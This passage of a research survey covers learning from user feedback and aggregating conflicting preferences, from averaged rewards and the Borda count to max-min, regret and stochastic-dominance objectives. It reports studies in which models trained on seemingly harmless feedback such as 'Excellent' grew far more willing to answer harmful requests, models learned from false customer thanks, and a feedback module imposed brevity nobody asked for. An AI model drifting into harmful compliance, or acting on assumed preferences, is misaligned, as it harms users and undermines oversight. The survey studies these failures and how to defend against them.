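The Specialist's input does not identify the user. In one case that the paper prints in full, a user wants an email asking their manager for feedback on a dashboard and advice on whether and how to share it with the team. The Generalist's draft covers every point, but the Specialist outputs APPLY with instructions to shorten the opening and turn the questions into bullets, so that "a busy manager" can scan the email.

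The user had not said the manager was busy or asked for a short email. An automatic judge preferred the shorter version, and many users would too. But some users like to write warm, full emails to their manager. For them, the Specialist has applied a preference for brevity that it presumably learned from other people's feedback, even though SLIFT correctly kept that preference out of the default behavior.

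The Specialist intervenes rarely enough to limit the harm. With Ministral3-14B, its edits changed about 12% of the answers on AlpacaEval and 2% of those to new WildFB requests. It is also instructed not to assume preferences it cannot observe. But caution doesn't help much when two users want opposite things. If one person loves kitchen analogies and another hates them, both comments are Specs, and the Specialist still has to give one output for the same request and draft. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* doesn't break down its results by user, so it's unclear whether some users got worse answers while the average rose.

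### When the learning goes on for weeks

SLIFT's longest test has two rounds of training, and Qwen3-8B's MemoryBench score rose in both, from 49.2 to 53.1 and then to 54.9. In two other studies from 2026 with many more rounds, models got worse.

Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, studied 127 copies of small Qwen3 models, most with 0.6 billion parameters. Each copy attempted 30 tasks a day, and each night the software trained an adapter on the attempts a judge had accepted. Most copies worked in a simulated online shop and took regular tests on 50 shopping requests they never trained on. When the judge knew the true outcome, the average score rose from 13 to 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed there.

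Copies that judged their own work while seeing the simulated customer's comments also improved at first. In a year-long run of five copies, the average peaked at 52 around day 6, fell back to 15 by day 14, and was 5 at the end of the year.

Kongsilp then used a separate, frozen model as the judge, showing it only the customers' requests and reactions. An early version classified "thank you so much for trying to help me!" as praise, although the model had bought nothing for that customer. Three of the five copies trained with this judge fell to between 0 and 3 after one night, having learned from one to three such messages. A stricter version ignored any reaction that wasn't a clear verdict, and four of its five copies scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks. Although at most a tenth of their lessons were failed attempts, those four had fallen to between 9 and 22 by day 60, for reasons that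 are still unknown.

A different problem appeared in a customer-service test, where the simulated customers couldn't see the company's database and often thanked the model for changes it had never made. Of the conversations that the strict judge accepted, 80% were failures. Over 30 days, a 1.7-billion-parameter model's task completion rate fell from 23% to 4%. It fell to 13% even when the model learned only from conversations that had truly succeeded.

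All the users in this study were simulated, and the models were far smaller than those behind commercial chatbots. In the shop, a collapse mostly meant that the model stopped pressing the buy button. The copies that learned from true outcomes also, unlike the others, got no second attempts at failed tasks and no preference pairs from them. Still, the study gives developers a reason to distrust users' thanks as a training signal, especially from users who cannot check the work.

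Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, studied a loss of safety instead of skill. They used the same basic procedure as SDPO, with each updated model supplying the next hindsight probabilities. They trained on 20 harmful requests that the models initially refused or answered safely, and replaced the complaint with harmless text, which in one condition was just the word "Excellent".

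Training made the models much more willing to help with other harmful requests. On SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe questions, Qwen3 14B's compliance rose from 31% to 97%, and Phi-4 14B's from 26% to 94%. A remark about liking owls had a similar effect. The control, an instruction not to help, didn't make the models less safe.

The team then replaced the fixed word with comments from a simulated user, in a setup modeled on Kleine Buening and colleagues' tests. Although the user had instructions to accept refusals and praised the first ones, Qwen3 14B's compliance rose from 31% to as much as 64%. The models' performance on math and ordinary instructions held up, so a developer who tested only general ability would have missed the change.

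Abdel Sadek and colleagues suspect that the extra text slightly changes the probabilities of an answer's first few words, which strongly influence whether a model refuses, and that each round adds to the previous round's shift. This would fit their finding that larger models were affected more, since larger models respond more strongly to the prompt. In the Qwen3 family, the effect grew from nothing at 0.6 billion parameters to a rise of 64 percentage points at 32 billion. Kleine Buening and colleagues suspected that the same responsiveness helps larger models learn from complaints.

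These numbers are close to the worst case, because the team picked the stage of training when each model complied most with harmful requests, leaving out models that had begun to write nonsense. Randomly chosen harmless prompts didn't cause the problem, though some deliberately selected ones did. A developer who trains on a broad mix of conversations may therefore see a much weaker effect, or none.

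### What each restraint protects

Developers have several general ways to limit side effects, and these experiments give some idea of how well they work. None of the studies compares them all under the same conditions.

A KL penalty or similar anchor protects the model's behavior on the prompts it covers. C3PO anchors the model on prompts outside the rule's scope, where the unwanted changes would occur. SLIFT applies its anchor to the same conversations that supply the Fixes, so it limits how far a correction goes on those requests and only indirectly affects the model's behavior on other people's requests. SLIFT's anchor also averages over the whole response, which could give very little weight to the dangerous shift if Abdel Sadek and colleagues are right that it occurs in the first few words. Their training had no anchor to the original model, so it remains unknown whether one would have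 helped.

Anchoring a model more tightly to its original behavior can make it follow corrections less well. Stephan and colleagues tried a stricter version of C3PO that matched the original model's full set of probabilities on prompts outside a rule's scope, and the model then followed the rules much less well where they did apply. An anchor also preserves the original model's behavior when some users had good reason to complain about it.

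*Replay*, which mixes old training examples into each new round, protects the lessons that are still in the store. Kongsilp's models replayed their 150 most recent examples every night, but many still declined. The study has no runs without replay, so it cannot show whether they would have declined faster without it. Replay also repeats bad lessons along with good ones and reproduces any imbalance among them. In the customer-service test, about three quarters of the lessons from true successes concerned airline bookings. The larger model got somewhat better at those, while its success rate on phone support, which it never practiced, fell from 32% to 10%. Kongsilp proposes balancing the replayed examples across skills but hasn't tested it. A developer with many users would have to balance across people as well, since the store would otherwise hold few examples from someone who seldom writes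 feedback. To find out whether an earlier user's request still works, the developer needs a separate check like the one in CoAlign.

*On-policy* training uses responses that the current model writes without the extra text in its prompt. Training on what the model would already say should keep it closer to its existing behavior. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' experiments, this reduced the damage but did not prevent it. With "Excellent" as the extra text, compliance with harmful requests rose to between 47% and 57%, compared with well over 90% when the model wrote its training responses with the extra text in its prompt. The two methods also used opposite directions of KL divergence, so the source of the responses may not explain the whole difference. On-policy training also doesn't determine whose feedback the model should learn from.

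Separate adapters can keep lessons from overwriting each other. Stephan and colleagues tested ten pairs of rules by adding together the adapters for each pair, and the combined model followed both rules about as well as the single adapters had. They did not report testing rules that contradict each other. Kongsilp tried four adapter designs on models that judged their own work, including one that froze the old adapter every two days and started a new one. The average scores for all four designs were between 46 and 53 after one week and between 26 and 38 after two, so protecting old lessons didn't stop the decline.

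SLIFT's two adapters separate kinds of feedback, but all users share both. *UPSHIFT* (2026) instead leaves the shared model frozen and steers it for each user with that user's past conversations. It assumes that people who respond to an answer are, on average, trying to get a better one, though some are just moving on to the next step. As with Hao and colleagues' preference records, a misread message affects only the person who wrote it. But good corrections stay private too, so a user who points out a factual error fixes it only for themselves.

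## What a single averaged reward does to disagreement

A developer who wants one person's feedback to improve the model for others has to combine it with feedback from people who disagree. Developers usually pool everyone's comparisons and fit a single reward to them. How much this pooling matters depends on how often people disagree about the same responses, and few public datasets record that.

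### How often people disagree

PRISM, a dataset from 2024, links 27,172 comparisons to the 1,500 people who made them. But every participant had their own conversations, so no two people judged the same responses (Jha, 2026, *Whose Gold?*). Two participants' choices could differ because of their tastes or because they had asked about different things.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, addressed this with Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. It includes 2,582 prompts for which at least ten people judged the same responses. The team also surveyed 15,000 people there, who chose among four answers to everyday requests, some leaning toward traditional values, for example, and others toward secular ones. Most people's choices averaged out near the middle,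 but every country had substantial groups on each side. When 21 language models answered in English, nearly all their answers leaned the same way, and they matched only 41% of people's preferences.

In MultiPref, another dataset, two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each of 10,461 pairs of responses. Jha found that the two experts gave different verdicts on 50.1% of the pairs, though in some of these cases one expert called a tie. On 2,885 pairs, the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowdworkers, but the experts and the crowdworkers picked opposite winners on 9.2% of these pairs.

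Chance could produce a figure like that. If every judge had the same 82% probability of picking the better response and never called a tie, about 9% of such pairs would come out this way. So a disagreement rate alone doesn't show how much people's tastes differ.

### A 60/40 split

Suppose 60% of users prefer a short answer to some question and 40% prefer a long one. A Bradley-Terry reward model trained on their choices learns a score gap that corresponds to the short answer winning 60% of the time. The odds are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, so the gap is ln(1.5), or about 0.41. At this stage, the model represents the disagreement accurately.

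The next step exaggerates the majority's lead, because the best policy scales the reference model's probabilities by exp(*r*/β). If the reference model gives both answers equally often, the odds of a short answer become

exp(0.41/β) = 1.5^(1/β)

At β = 0.1, the odds in favor of the short answer are 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, so the trained model gives the short answer 98% of the time. Other values of β give very different results.

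| β | Odds of short to long | Share of short answers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 | 55% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 69% |
| 0.2 | 7.6 | 88% |
| 0.1 | 58 | 98% |
| 0.05 | 3,325 | 99.97% |

The trained model matches the users' split only at β = 1, and only because the reference model was evenly divided. If the reference model had given short answers 10% of the time, the trained model would give them 14% of the time at β = 1 and 87% at β = 0.1.

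*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) calls this narrowing *preference collapse*. It adds that many developers take a majority vote on each comparison before training. The 60/40 split then looks unanimous, and nothing in the data limits how large the gap can grow.

The collapse can be an improvement by the higher-average standard. If all users care equally, a model that always answers briefly pleases the 60% who want brief answers, while one that answers briefly 60% of the time gives users what they want in only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of cases. The other 40% of users are worse off, because they used to get a long answer half the time and now get one about 2% of the time.

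### When the minority cares more

Now suppose the minority has a much stronger preference. For 60% of users, the short answer scores 2 points higher than the long one. For the other 40%, perhaps students who need every step, it scores 6 points lower. Under Bradley-Terry, the first group picks the short answer 88% of the time and the second group picks it 0.2% of the time. Overall, the short answer wins

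0.6 × 0.88 + 0.4 × 0.002 = 53%

of comparisons. The reward model learns a gap of 0.12 in favor of the short answer. But the average of the users' own gaps is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 6 = −1.2, which favors the long one. With an even reference model and β = 0.1, training on the learned reward produces short answers about 76% of the time, while training on the true average would produce almost none.

The error arises because a choice reveals little about how strong a strong preference is. Tripling the gap between someone's rewards for two responses from 2 to 6 points only raises the chance that they pick their favorite from 88% to 99.8%.

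The 6-point group may not have more at stake. Bradley-Terry scores measure how consistently people choose, and someone may always pick long answers out of habit. Adding scores across people assumes that a point represents the same benefit to each of them.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

In this example, the reward model's input doesn't include each judge's group. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for information that affects people's judgments but is missing from the reward model's input. Its method estimates a range of scores for each response instead of a single score. A wide range may indicate hidden context, and the developer can then train the model to avoid responses that might score very badly.

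Siththaranjan and colleagues also connected RLHF to an old result about voting. With hidden context, Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by their *Borda count*, a rule that Jean-Charles de Borda proposed for elections in the 18th century. In this setting, a response's Borda count is the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative:

Borda(*y*) = average over alternatives *y*′ of P(*y* beats *y*′)

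Halpern and colleagues prove that the trained scores rank responses in the order of their actual average win rates. Training ends when no change to a single score can reduce the loss, and at that point each response's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so it also means a higher actual one.

The proof assumes unlimited data and a separate score for every response. Real reward models compute all their scores from shared weights, so they can get even a unanimous preference wrong. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem by Ge and colleagues showing that a simple reward model can reverse the order in which every annotator ranks two responses.

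The Borda count tends to favor responses that few people dislike. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) extends the result to DPO and gives an example with three equal groups of users and three summary lengths.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Group B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Group C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average score | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

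The medium summary has the lowest average score, but it wins 50.3% of its comparisons with each of the others, so it has the highest Borda count. If the reference model is equally likely to produce each summary and β = 0.1, DPO would produce medium summaries 36% of the time, while the policy with the best average score would produce them less than 2% of the time. Shirali and colleagues call this "mediocrity promotion". But the medium summary is the only one that gives every group something, so it is the best choice if summaries are judged by how they serve the worst-off group.

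The Borda count also depends on which alternatives people see. In another of the team's examples, two groups disagree about two responses, and a third response makes up 2% of the sampled alternatives. Raising its share to 4% reverses the ranking of the first two, because one of them does better against the third. More data would not fix this. The team also estimated scores for the options in 1,519 questions from Pew opinion surveys. Changing how often each option appeared as an alternative could change the Borda ranking in 306 questions and the top choice in 136.

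For chatbots, the alternatives usually come from language models and tend to resemble each other, and people can't show a preference for a kind of response they aren't offered. Zhang and colleagues found that when a model wrote four responses separately, on average only 15% of the sets included one that expressed traditional values. Asking the model to write four responses with diverse values in one go raised this to 60%.

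### Aiming for the true average

Shirali and colleagues argue that if everyone must share one policy, it should maximize the average of the groups' rewards. Adding ten to all of one group's scores doesn't change any of its choices, so the shift can't be detected from comparisons. It doesn't change the ranking by average either, because every response's average rises by the same amount. But it can change which response is best for the worst-off group. Suppose one group gives the short answer 2 and the long one 0, while another gives them −3 and 3. The lowest score is −3 for the short answer and 0 for the long one, so the long one is better for the worst-off group. After adding ten to the second group's scores, the lowest scores are 2 and 0, so the short answer is better.

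The team proves that, under mild conditions, only weighted averages avoid this problem. Max-min objectives therefore need some other basis for comparing groups' scores. Equal weights are the natural default, but the team accepts that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight.

Unfortunately, no method can reliably learn the average from anonymous comparisons. The 53% win rate in the earlier example could also come from a population in which everyone leans slightly toward short answers. To improve on this, the developer needs to know at least which judgments came from the same person. If each comparison comes with a second one by the same user, the developer can estimate how much people's score gaps vary and use the approximation

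P(short wins) ≈ σ(*m*) + ½ σ″(*m*) *V*

where *m* is the average gap, *V* is its variance across users, σ is the Bradley-Terry curve that turns a gap into a probability, and σ″ measures how that curve bends. Ordinary DPO in effect leaves out the second term, so it reads a 53% win rate as an average gap of 0.12.

To estimate *V*, Shirali and colleagues train a second model to predict pairs of choices by the same person. If one of a person's choices helps predict the other, people's preferences differ in lasting ways. With perfect estimates, their correction would put the average gap in the earlier example at about −1.3, where the true value is −1.2. The formula is an approximation, so it won't always come this close. In a small simulation with three groups, ordinary DPO favored a compromise between them, while the corrected version favored the responses with the highest average reward.

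If a richer dataset contains a judgment from every group on every comparison, the useful cases are the unanimous ones. Suppose two equally large groups have gaps of +2 and −6. The chance that both pick the short answer is 0.2%, and the chance that both pick the long one is 11.9%. The logarithm of these odds is −4, which is exactly the sum of the two gaps, so dividing by two gives the average gap. A loss that uses only unanimous comparisons can therefore find the best policy, but in this example it discards 88% of the data.

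Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three groups, any *consistent* loss that trains the policy directly on comparisons must ignore every comparison on which the groups disagree. A loss is consistent if it leads to the best policy given enough data. The restriction arises because the policy stores only the average gap between two responses' rewards, while the chance that the groups split in a particular way depends on each group's own gap. A developer can use all the data by training a separate reward model for each group and averaging the scores, but this requires knowing the groups and storing several models.

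In the team's test with Llama-3-8B, these problems had a modest effect. One simulated group preferred long text, one short and one medium-length. An ordinary reward model matched the true average on 89.6% of test pairs, and one trained on unanimous judgments matched it on 93.9%. For DPO, the figures were 67.4% and 71.7%.

### How much welfare comparisons can lose

Researchers who study voting measure this kind of loss as *distortion*. In the strong-minority example, dividing the scores by ten puts them between 0 and 1. Then 60% of users score the short answer 0.2 and the long answer 0, while the other 40% score the short answer 0 and the long answer 0.6. The average is 0.12 for the short answer and 0.24 for the long one. If people choose as before, RLHF without a KL penalty always gives the short answer, so the ratio of the best possible welfare to the actual welfare is 0.24/0.12 = 2. A policy's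 distortion is the largest such ratio among all populations that could have produced the same comparisons.

Gölz and colleagues (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated bounds on worst-case distortion. These depend on η, which measures how reliably people pick the response with the higher score (in the example, η = 10). When η is large and each person makes one comparison, every method has a worst-case distortion of at least about η/2. For RLHF without a KL penalty, the worst case is at least about η and grows no faster than η². The worst case gets worse as people choose more reliably, because people with mild preferences then choose almost as consistently as people with strong ones.

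*Nash learning from human feedback* achieves the lower limit of η/2. It skips the reward model and looks for a policy whose responses win, on average, at least half of their comparisons with any other policy's responses. This still doesn't help a strong minority when there are only two answers, because without a KL penalty, Nash learning always gives the answer that wins most comparisons, which is the short one in the example.

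Gölz and colleagues found that, with a KL penalty, RLHF's distortion can be exponentially worse than Nash learning's, and that it has no upper limit if the compared responses aren't drawn independently. These are all worst cases, so they don't show how much welfare users of real chatbots lose.

### Telling noise from real differences

Averaging is easier to defend when disagreement is mostly noise. Whether it is noise depends on why the developer consults annotators, according to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026). If annotators are applying the developer's standards or judging whether a statement is true, disagreement suggests that some of them made mistakes, which a majority vote can cancel out. If the developer wants to know what a community prefers, the spread of opinion is part of the information the developer needs.

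A 60/40 split between short and long answers can arise in two ways. Every user may pick the short answer 60% of the time because they find the two nearly equal, in which case a model that always answers briefly makes nobody much worse off. Or 60% of users may always want short answers and 40% always want long ones. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that no number of anonymous either/or choices is enough to tell these two situations apart.

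Asking the same people twice can distinguish a 60/40 split caused by noise from one caused by two firm camps. In both cases, two randomly chosen people will disagree 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of the time. One person asked twice will also give different answers 48% of the time if the split is noise, but will repeat their answer if there are two firm camps. Subtracting the rate at which people disagree with themselves from the rate at which they disagree with each other leaves the disagreement that comes from lasting differences. Saravanan and colleagues also recommend letting people decline to choose, since a forced choice hides indifference. They tested their method only on simulated data.

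In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response in only 68% of them. They contradicted themselves more often than InstructGPT's contractors contradicted each other, which shows why a developer comparing the two kinds of disagreement has to measure both with the same people and questions. If the developer repeats the questions too soon, people may remember their answers and seem more consistent than they are, but if the developer waits too long, they may change their minds.

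Excluding a few careless annotators probably won't remove the noise. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that most annotators in the PluriHarms dataset were more consistent than chance, and that inconsistency varied gradually across annotators, with no separate cluster of bad judges.

When the differences are real, a developer can still defend averaging as a form of majority rule. Coyne notes that people have more reason to accept majority rule when they vote on many issues, because they can expect to win some of them. But a user who wants long answers may lose on nearly every prompt. The developer could instead prioritize the worst-served group, or let the model respond differently to different users.

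## Training objectives that protect the worst-served users

Training a model to maximize average reward can favor a majority's mild preference over a minority's strong one, so several research teams have trained models on other objectives. The choice of objective can determine which model a developer releases. Suppose group A contains 70% of users and group B 30%, and the current model gives both groups a welfare of 0.60 on a shared scale. The developer has trained three candidate updates.

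| Model | Group A (70%) | Group B (30%) | Average | Worse-off group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.600 | 0.60 |
| P | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.750 | 0.40 |
| Q | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.665 | 0.65 |
| R | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.676 | 0.62 |

P has the highest average, but it reduces group B's welfare by a third. A max-min objective selects Q, because the worse-off group has 0.65 under Q, more than under P or R. A developer who refuses to harm either group must reject P, and R has a higher average than Q.

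Economists call a change a *Pareto improvement* if it makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. Both Q and R qualify, but we can't use this test to choose between them, because switching from either one to the other would make one of the groups worse off.

A max-min objective can itself cause a regression because it doesn't account for each group's previous score. Suppose the current model instead gives group A, which makes up 70% of users, a score of 0.90 and group B 0.30, and an update would change these to 0.60 and 0.50. The objective favors the update because the lowest score rises from 0.30 to 0.50, even though group A loses a third of its welfare and the average falls from 0.72 to 0.57. Some people would still call the update fair.

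### Training for the worst-served group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, applied the max-min idea to RLHF. They look for the policy that makes this quantity as large as possible:

min over groups *u* of (average reward for *u*) − β × KL(policy, reference model)

The developer may not know who belongs to which group, so the method infers the groups from people's choices. It starts with several reward models, assigns each person to the one that best predicts their choices, retrains each reward model on the choices of the people assigned to it, and repeats the assignment and retraining until the assignments settle. It then trains the language model. At each step, it estimates every group's average reward and updates the language model to raise the reward of the group with the lowest average.

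The team first tested max-min training with GPT-2 on film reviews. In the simulated data, 80% of people wanted positive reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Training on a pooled reward produced reviews that were positive but long, while max-min training produced reviews that were positive and short. A review can be both, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when users' preferences conflict.

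A larger test used Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 simulating users from three pairs of groups. GPT-4 also compared each trained model with the original on 50 prompts. The table shows the percentage each trained model won.

| Training | Pair 1, A | Pair 1, B | Pair 2, A | Pair 2, B | Pair 3, A | Pair 3, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min | 57.5 | 60.0 | 54.5 | 56.0 | 57.8 | 55.6 |
| Pooled reward, equal groups | 56.0 | 52.0 | 53.7 | 54.0 | 55.9 | 52.6 |
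| Pooled reward, ten A users per B user | 55.1 | 45.1 | 54.0 | 46.0 | 56.0 | 45.0 |

A score below 50 means that GPT-4, judging for that group, preferred the original model. When group B was a small minority, training on a pooled reward improved the model for all three majorities and made it somewhat worse for all three minorities. Max-min training improved it for every group. But the reward models for max-min training learned from an even mix of users, so it is fairer to compare it with the equal-groups row, where its advantage ranges from 1 to 8 points. With only 50 prompts, the smaller differences could easily be due to chance.

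Later work addresses practical weaknesses of this method. A separate reward model for a very small group has little data to learn from. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) therefore has the groups' reward models share a layer, and reports better scores than MaxMin-RLHF for minorities as small as 1%. *MPO* (2025) notes that training several reward models takes a lot of computation and that balancing competing goals can make training unstable.

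*Group robust preference optimization* avoids separate reward models by building the worst-case goal into DPO. Its initials, GRPO, are the same as those of group relative policy optimization, a common reinforcement learning algorithm in which the "groups" are sets of responses to the same prompt. In the method that Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, present, the groups are people. The policy should minimize

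max over groups *g* of *L*(DPO, comparisons from group *g*)

The software gives each group a weight. After each comparison, it multiplies the weight of the group the comparison came from by an exponential of the loss, rescales all the weights to sum to one, and takes a DPO step scaled by that group's weight. A correction for group size keeps large groups from dominating. If two groups start with equal weights and their losses stay at 0.5 and 0.9, ten rounds with a weight-update step size of 0.1 bring the weights to about 40% and 60%. The policy then learns more from the second group, whose loss should start to fall.

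Ramesh and colleagues trained Gemma-2B on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, treating each country's most popular answer to a question as the preferred response. Over five runs, their method raised accuracy for the worst-served country and narrowed the gap between countries, compared with the same kind of training without group weights. If the team numbered the countries in the order listed, the two worst-served were Egypt and Japan, and Japan had the most data, so giving extra weight to groups with little data would have overlooked Japan.

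The prompts in this experiment included the group, so the model could answer a question differently for Nigeria and Japan. The experiment therefore tested whether a model learns some groups' preferences less well than others, not how it should choose when everyone must get the same answer. The researchers acknowledge that focusing on the worst case may lower average performance, and they provide a setting to adjust the balance between the two.

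A high loss doesn't always mean that a model serves a group badly. If a group's members choose between two responses at random, no policy can bring their loss below ln 2, or about 0.69. The group's weight may then keep growing although the model has nothing left to learn from them. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, instead minimize the largest *regret*, which compares each group's reward with what it could have had:

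regret for group *k* = reward under the best policy for *k* − reward under the shared policy

If P, Q and R are the only options besides the current model, the best available score is 0.90 for group A and 0.70 for group B. The largest regret is 0.30 for P, 0.25 for Q and 0.20 for R, so this rule selects R. As the previous section showed, adding ten to all of one group's scores can change which response a max-min objective picks. It doesn't change regret, because the ten is added to both the group's best available score and the score it actually gets, and cancels. But each group's regret depends on the best option found for it so far. If a developer found a new model that gave group A 1.20, even one that was terrible for group B, group A's regret under all the existing candidates would rise by 0.30 and the rule would switch to P.

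### Between the average and the worst case

A developer who finds max-min too extreme and averaging too harsh can use a goal in between. Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, use a family of averages called power means:

welfare = (Σᵢ αᵢ *r*ᵢ^*p*)^(1/*p*), with *p* ≤ 1

where *r*ᵢ is a score and αᵢ is its weight. With *p* = 1 this is the ordinary weighted average. As *p* falls, low scores count for more, and as it approaches minus infinity only the lowest score matters. Applied to the two groups in the opening example, *p* = 1 selects P and a very negative *p* selects Q. At *p* = −1 the winner is R, with 0.674 against 0.664 for Q and 0.655 for P. That R also harms nobody is a coincidence, because the formula doesn't include the current model's scores.

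Xiong and Singh apply power means to objectives such as harmlessness, helpfulness and humor, and define groups by how they weigh those objectives. Power means are awkward to train on directly, so their method turns the problem into a series of weighted averages. The developer specifies a *target set* of all the score combinations that would be good enough. Suppose a model scores 0.5 on harmlessness and 0.4 on humor, and the target is at least 0.6 on both. The nearest acceptable point is (0.6, 0.6), which is 0.1 away on harmlessness and 0.2 away on humor, so in the next round harmlessness gets a third of the weight and humor two thirds.

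The software repeats this step, called the *projection*, as the scores change. In the practical version, the developer trains one model per objective beforehand. The software can then apply a new set of weights by combining those models' output probabilities, without further training.

With several groups, the developer can aim for scores that lie in every group's target set, which Xiong and Singh call *consensus*. If no policy achieves this, the method finds one that comes as close as possible. The developer can instead minimize a combined measure of how far the model falls short of each group's target.

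Experiments on Llama-2-7B compared the projection method with max-min training, using existing reward models to supply the scores. Max-min training had the higher worst score for harmlessness and humor (1.146 against 1.097), but the projection method did better for harmlessness and helpfulness (0.034 against −0.135). The projection method also came closer to the consensus target in seven of ten tests with two groups, and its largest miss was 0.708, compared with 1.342 for max-min.

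The tests used formulas to represent the groups instead of real people, and in half of the tests the groups barely conflicted. The second group's formula only required that harmlessness and helpfulness scores not fall below zero. Adding this group changed the projection method's distance from the target by at most 0.001 compared with serving the first group alone.

### Choosing whose feedback to collect

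A training objective can't help people whose preferences the data records badly. Developers increasingly use language models to guess what users would prefer, because human labels are expensive, and these guesses are better for some people than for others. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, study how to spend a limited budget of human labels. They score each person's data by how closely its labels match that person's real choices, and combine the scores with a formula much like the power mean. The value of asking person *i* for one more label is then roughly

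expected error removed × *w*ᵢ × (*U*ᵢ + 0.5)^(ρ − 1)

Here *U*ᵢ is the quality of person *i*'s data so far, and *w*ᵢ is any special priority the developer gives them. A lower ρ puts more weight on people with poor data. At ρ = −5, removing the same amount of error is worth 1.8 times as much for someone whose data scores 0.77 as for someone whose data scores 0.90. The software repeatedly picks the most valuable label and updates that person's score. It uses three larger models to estimate which guesses are likely to be wrong.

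The experiments used synthetic preferences for invented people from four regions. The team had Qwen3-4B guess these people's choices, replaced 20% of the guesses with true labels, and trained Qwen3-4B on the result. Compared with training on guesses alone, this gave 75 to 86% of the gain in average accuracy that a full set of true labels would have given. The best rival method for choosing which guesses to replace gave 50 to 59%. The accuracy gap between the two methods was less than a point on average, but 0.7 to 1.3 points for the tenth of people whose choices were predicted worst.

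When the researchers doubled the weight of a randomly chosen tenth of the people, that tenth received over a third of the labels. The quality of its data rose by 9 to 10 points, but quality fell both on average and for the worst-represented people. Much of this difference disappeared after training, and in these tests finding the wrong guesses mattered more than choosing whose to fix first. In the two regions where the researchers compared four priority settings, final accuracy on any measure varied by at most 0.13 points for people in the training data.

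### A guarantee for every group

Nash learning achieves the lowest worst-case distortion (the ratio of the best possible welfare to the actual welfare) for the population as a whole, but some groups can do much worse. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the guarantee to every group on a list, even if the groups overlap.

Their algorithm keeps a separate mix of responses for each group, along with a weight. A young parent who works from home belongs to several groups, so they receive a weighted blend of those groups' mixes. After each comparison, the algorithm updates every group to which the person belongs. With enough data, no group's distortion exceeds

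(η/2) × (*e*^η + 1) / (*e*^η − 1)

where η again measures how reliably people choose the response they value more. This limit is about 1.08 at η = 1, 2.07 at η = 4 and 5 at η = 10. The amount of data required grows only slowly with the number of groups, but it doubles if the smallest group is half as large.

The proof also gives something close to a no-regression guarantee. Within each group, no fixed mix of responses that stays near the reference model can win noticeably more comparisons than it loses against the trained policy. This includes the reference model itself, so if the developer uses the current model as the reference, no group will prefer the current model to the updated one by more than a small margin. The guarantee covers how often people prefer one response to another, not how much they gain or lose, so a few members of a group could still end up much worse off.

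To test the algorithm, Brodkey and colleagues used ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. They sorted the people into six overlapping groups by characteristics such as age and coffee expertise, with one group containing everyone. The algorithm received one simulated choice per person. Under the algorithm, the distortion of the worst-served group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning and 1.12 when offering the four coffees at random, without learning. The methods that learned a single policy for everyone raised average welfare above the random level but lowered welfare for several groups.

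In a second test, Claude Haiku 4.5 played 16 kinds of people rating six explanations of why the sky is blue, two of which were factually wrong. The worst group's distortion was 1.07 with the new algorithm, 1.36 with Nash learning and 1.74 when answers were chosen at random. Neither test involved training a language model, since the algorithm only chose among a few fixed options. The guarantee also depends on knowing each user's groups when the model responds, so it doesn't apply when everyone has to receive the same output.

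### Moving only where everyone agrees

*Stochastically Dominant Preference Optimization* (Farajzadeh, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) avoids comparing one person's welfare with another's. Its method collects several outputs from the current model, has each user rank them, and moves probability only from outputs that every user ranks lower to outputs that every user ranks higher. The method is also abbreviated SDPO, but it is unrelated to the one that learns from users' follow-up messages.

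Suppose a model gives four responses equally often. One user ranks them 1, 2, 3, 4 from best to worst, and another ranks them 2, 1, 4, 3. Both users prefer responses 1 and 2 to responses 3 and 4, so the method can move probability from the lower pair to the upper pair. This leaves both users at least as well off on average, however strongly they prefer one response to another, so the developer only needs to know their rankings. The method can't move probability between responses 1 and 2, because the users disagree about which is better.

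*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) uses the term Pareto efficiency for a weaker condition. If everyone ranks one response above another, the policy must give the preferred response at least as much probability. A model that gave all four responses equally often would satisfy this condition, even though both users could do better.

Farajzadeh and colleagues tested their method on a simulated robot that had to cross a flat area. Both simulated users liked short routes, and one also wanted the robot to avoid certain regions. The table shows the gains over the starting policy, in standard deviations of that policy's reward.

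| Method | User 1 | User 2 | Equal mix of both rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted reward | 0.843 | −0.404 | 0.549 |
| Self-play preference optimization | 1.800 | −0.223 | 1.772 |
| Moving only where both agree | 0.620 | 0.438 | 1.090 |

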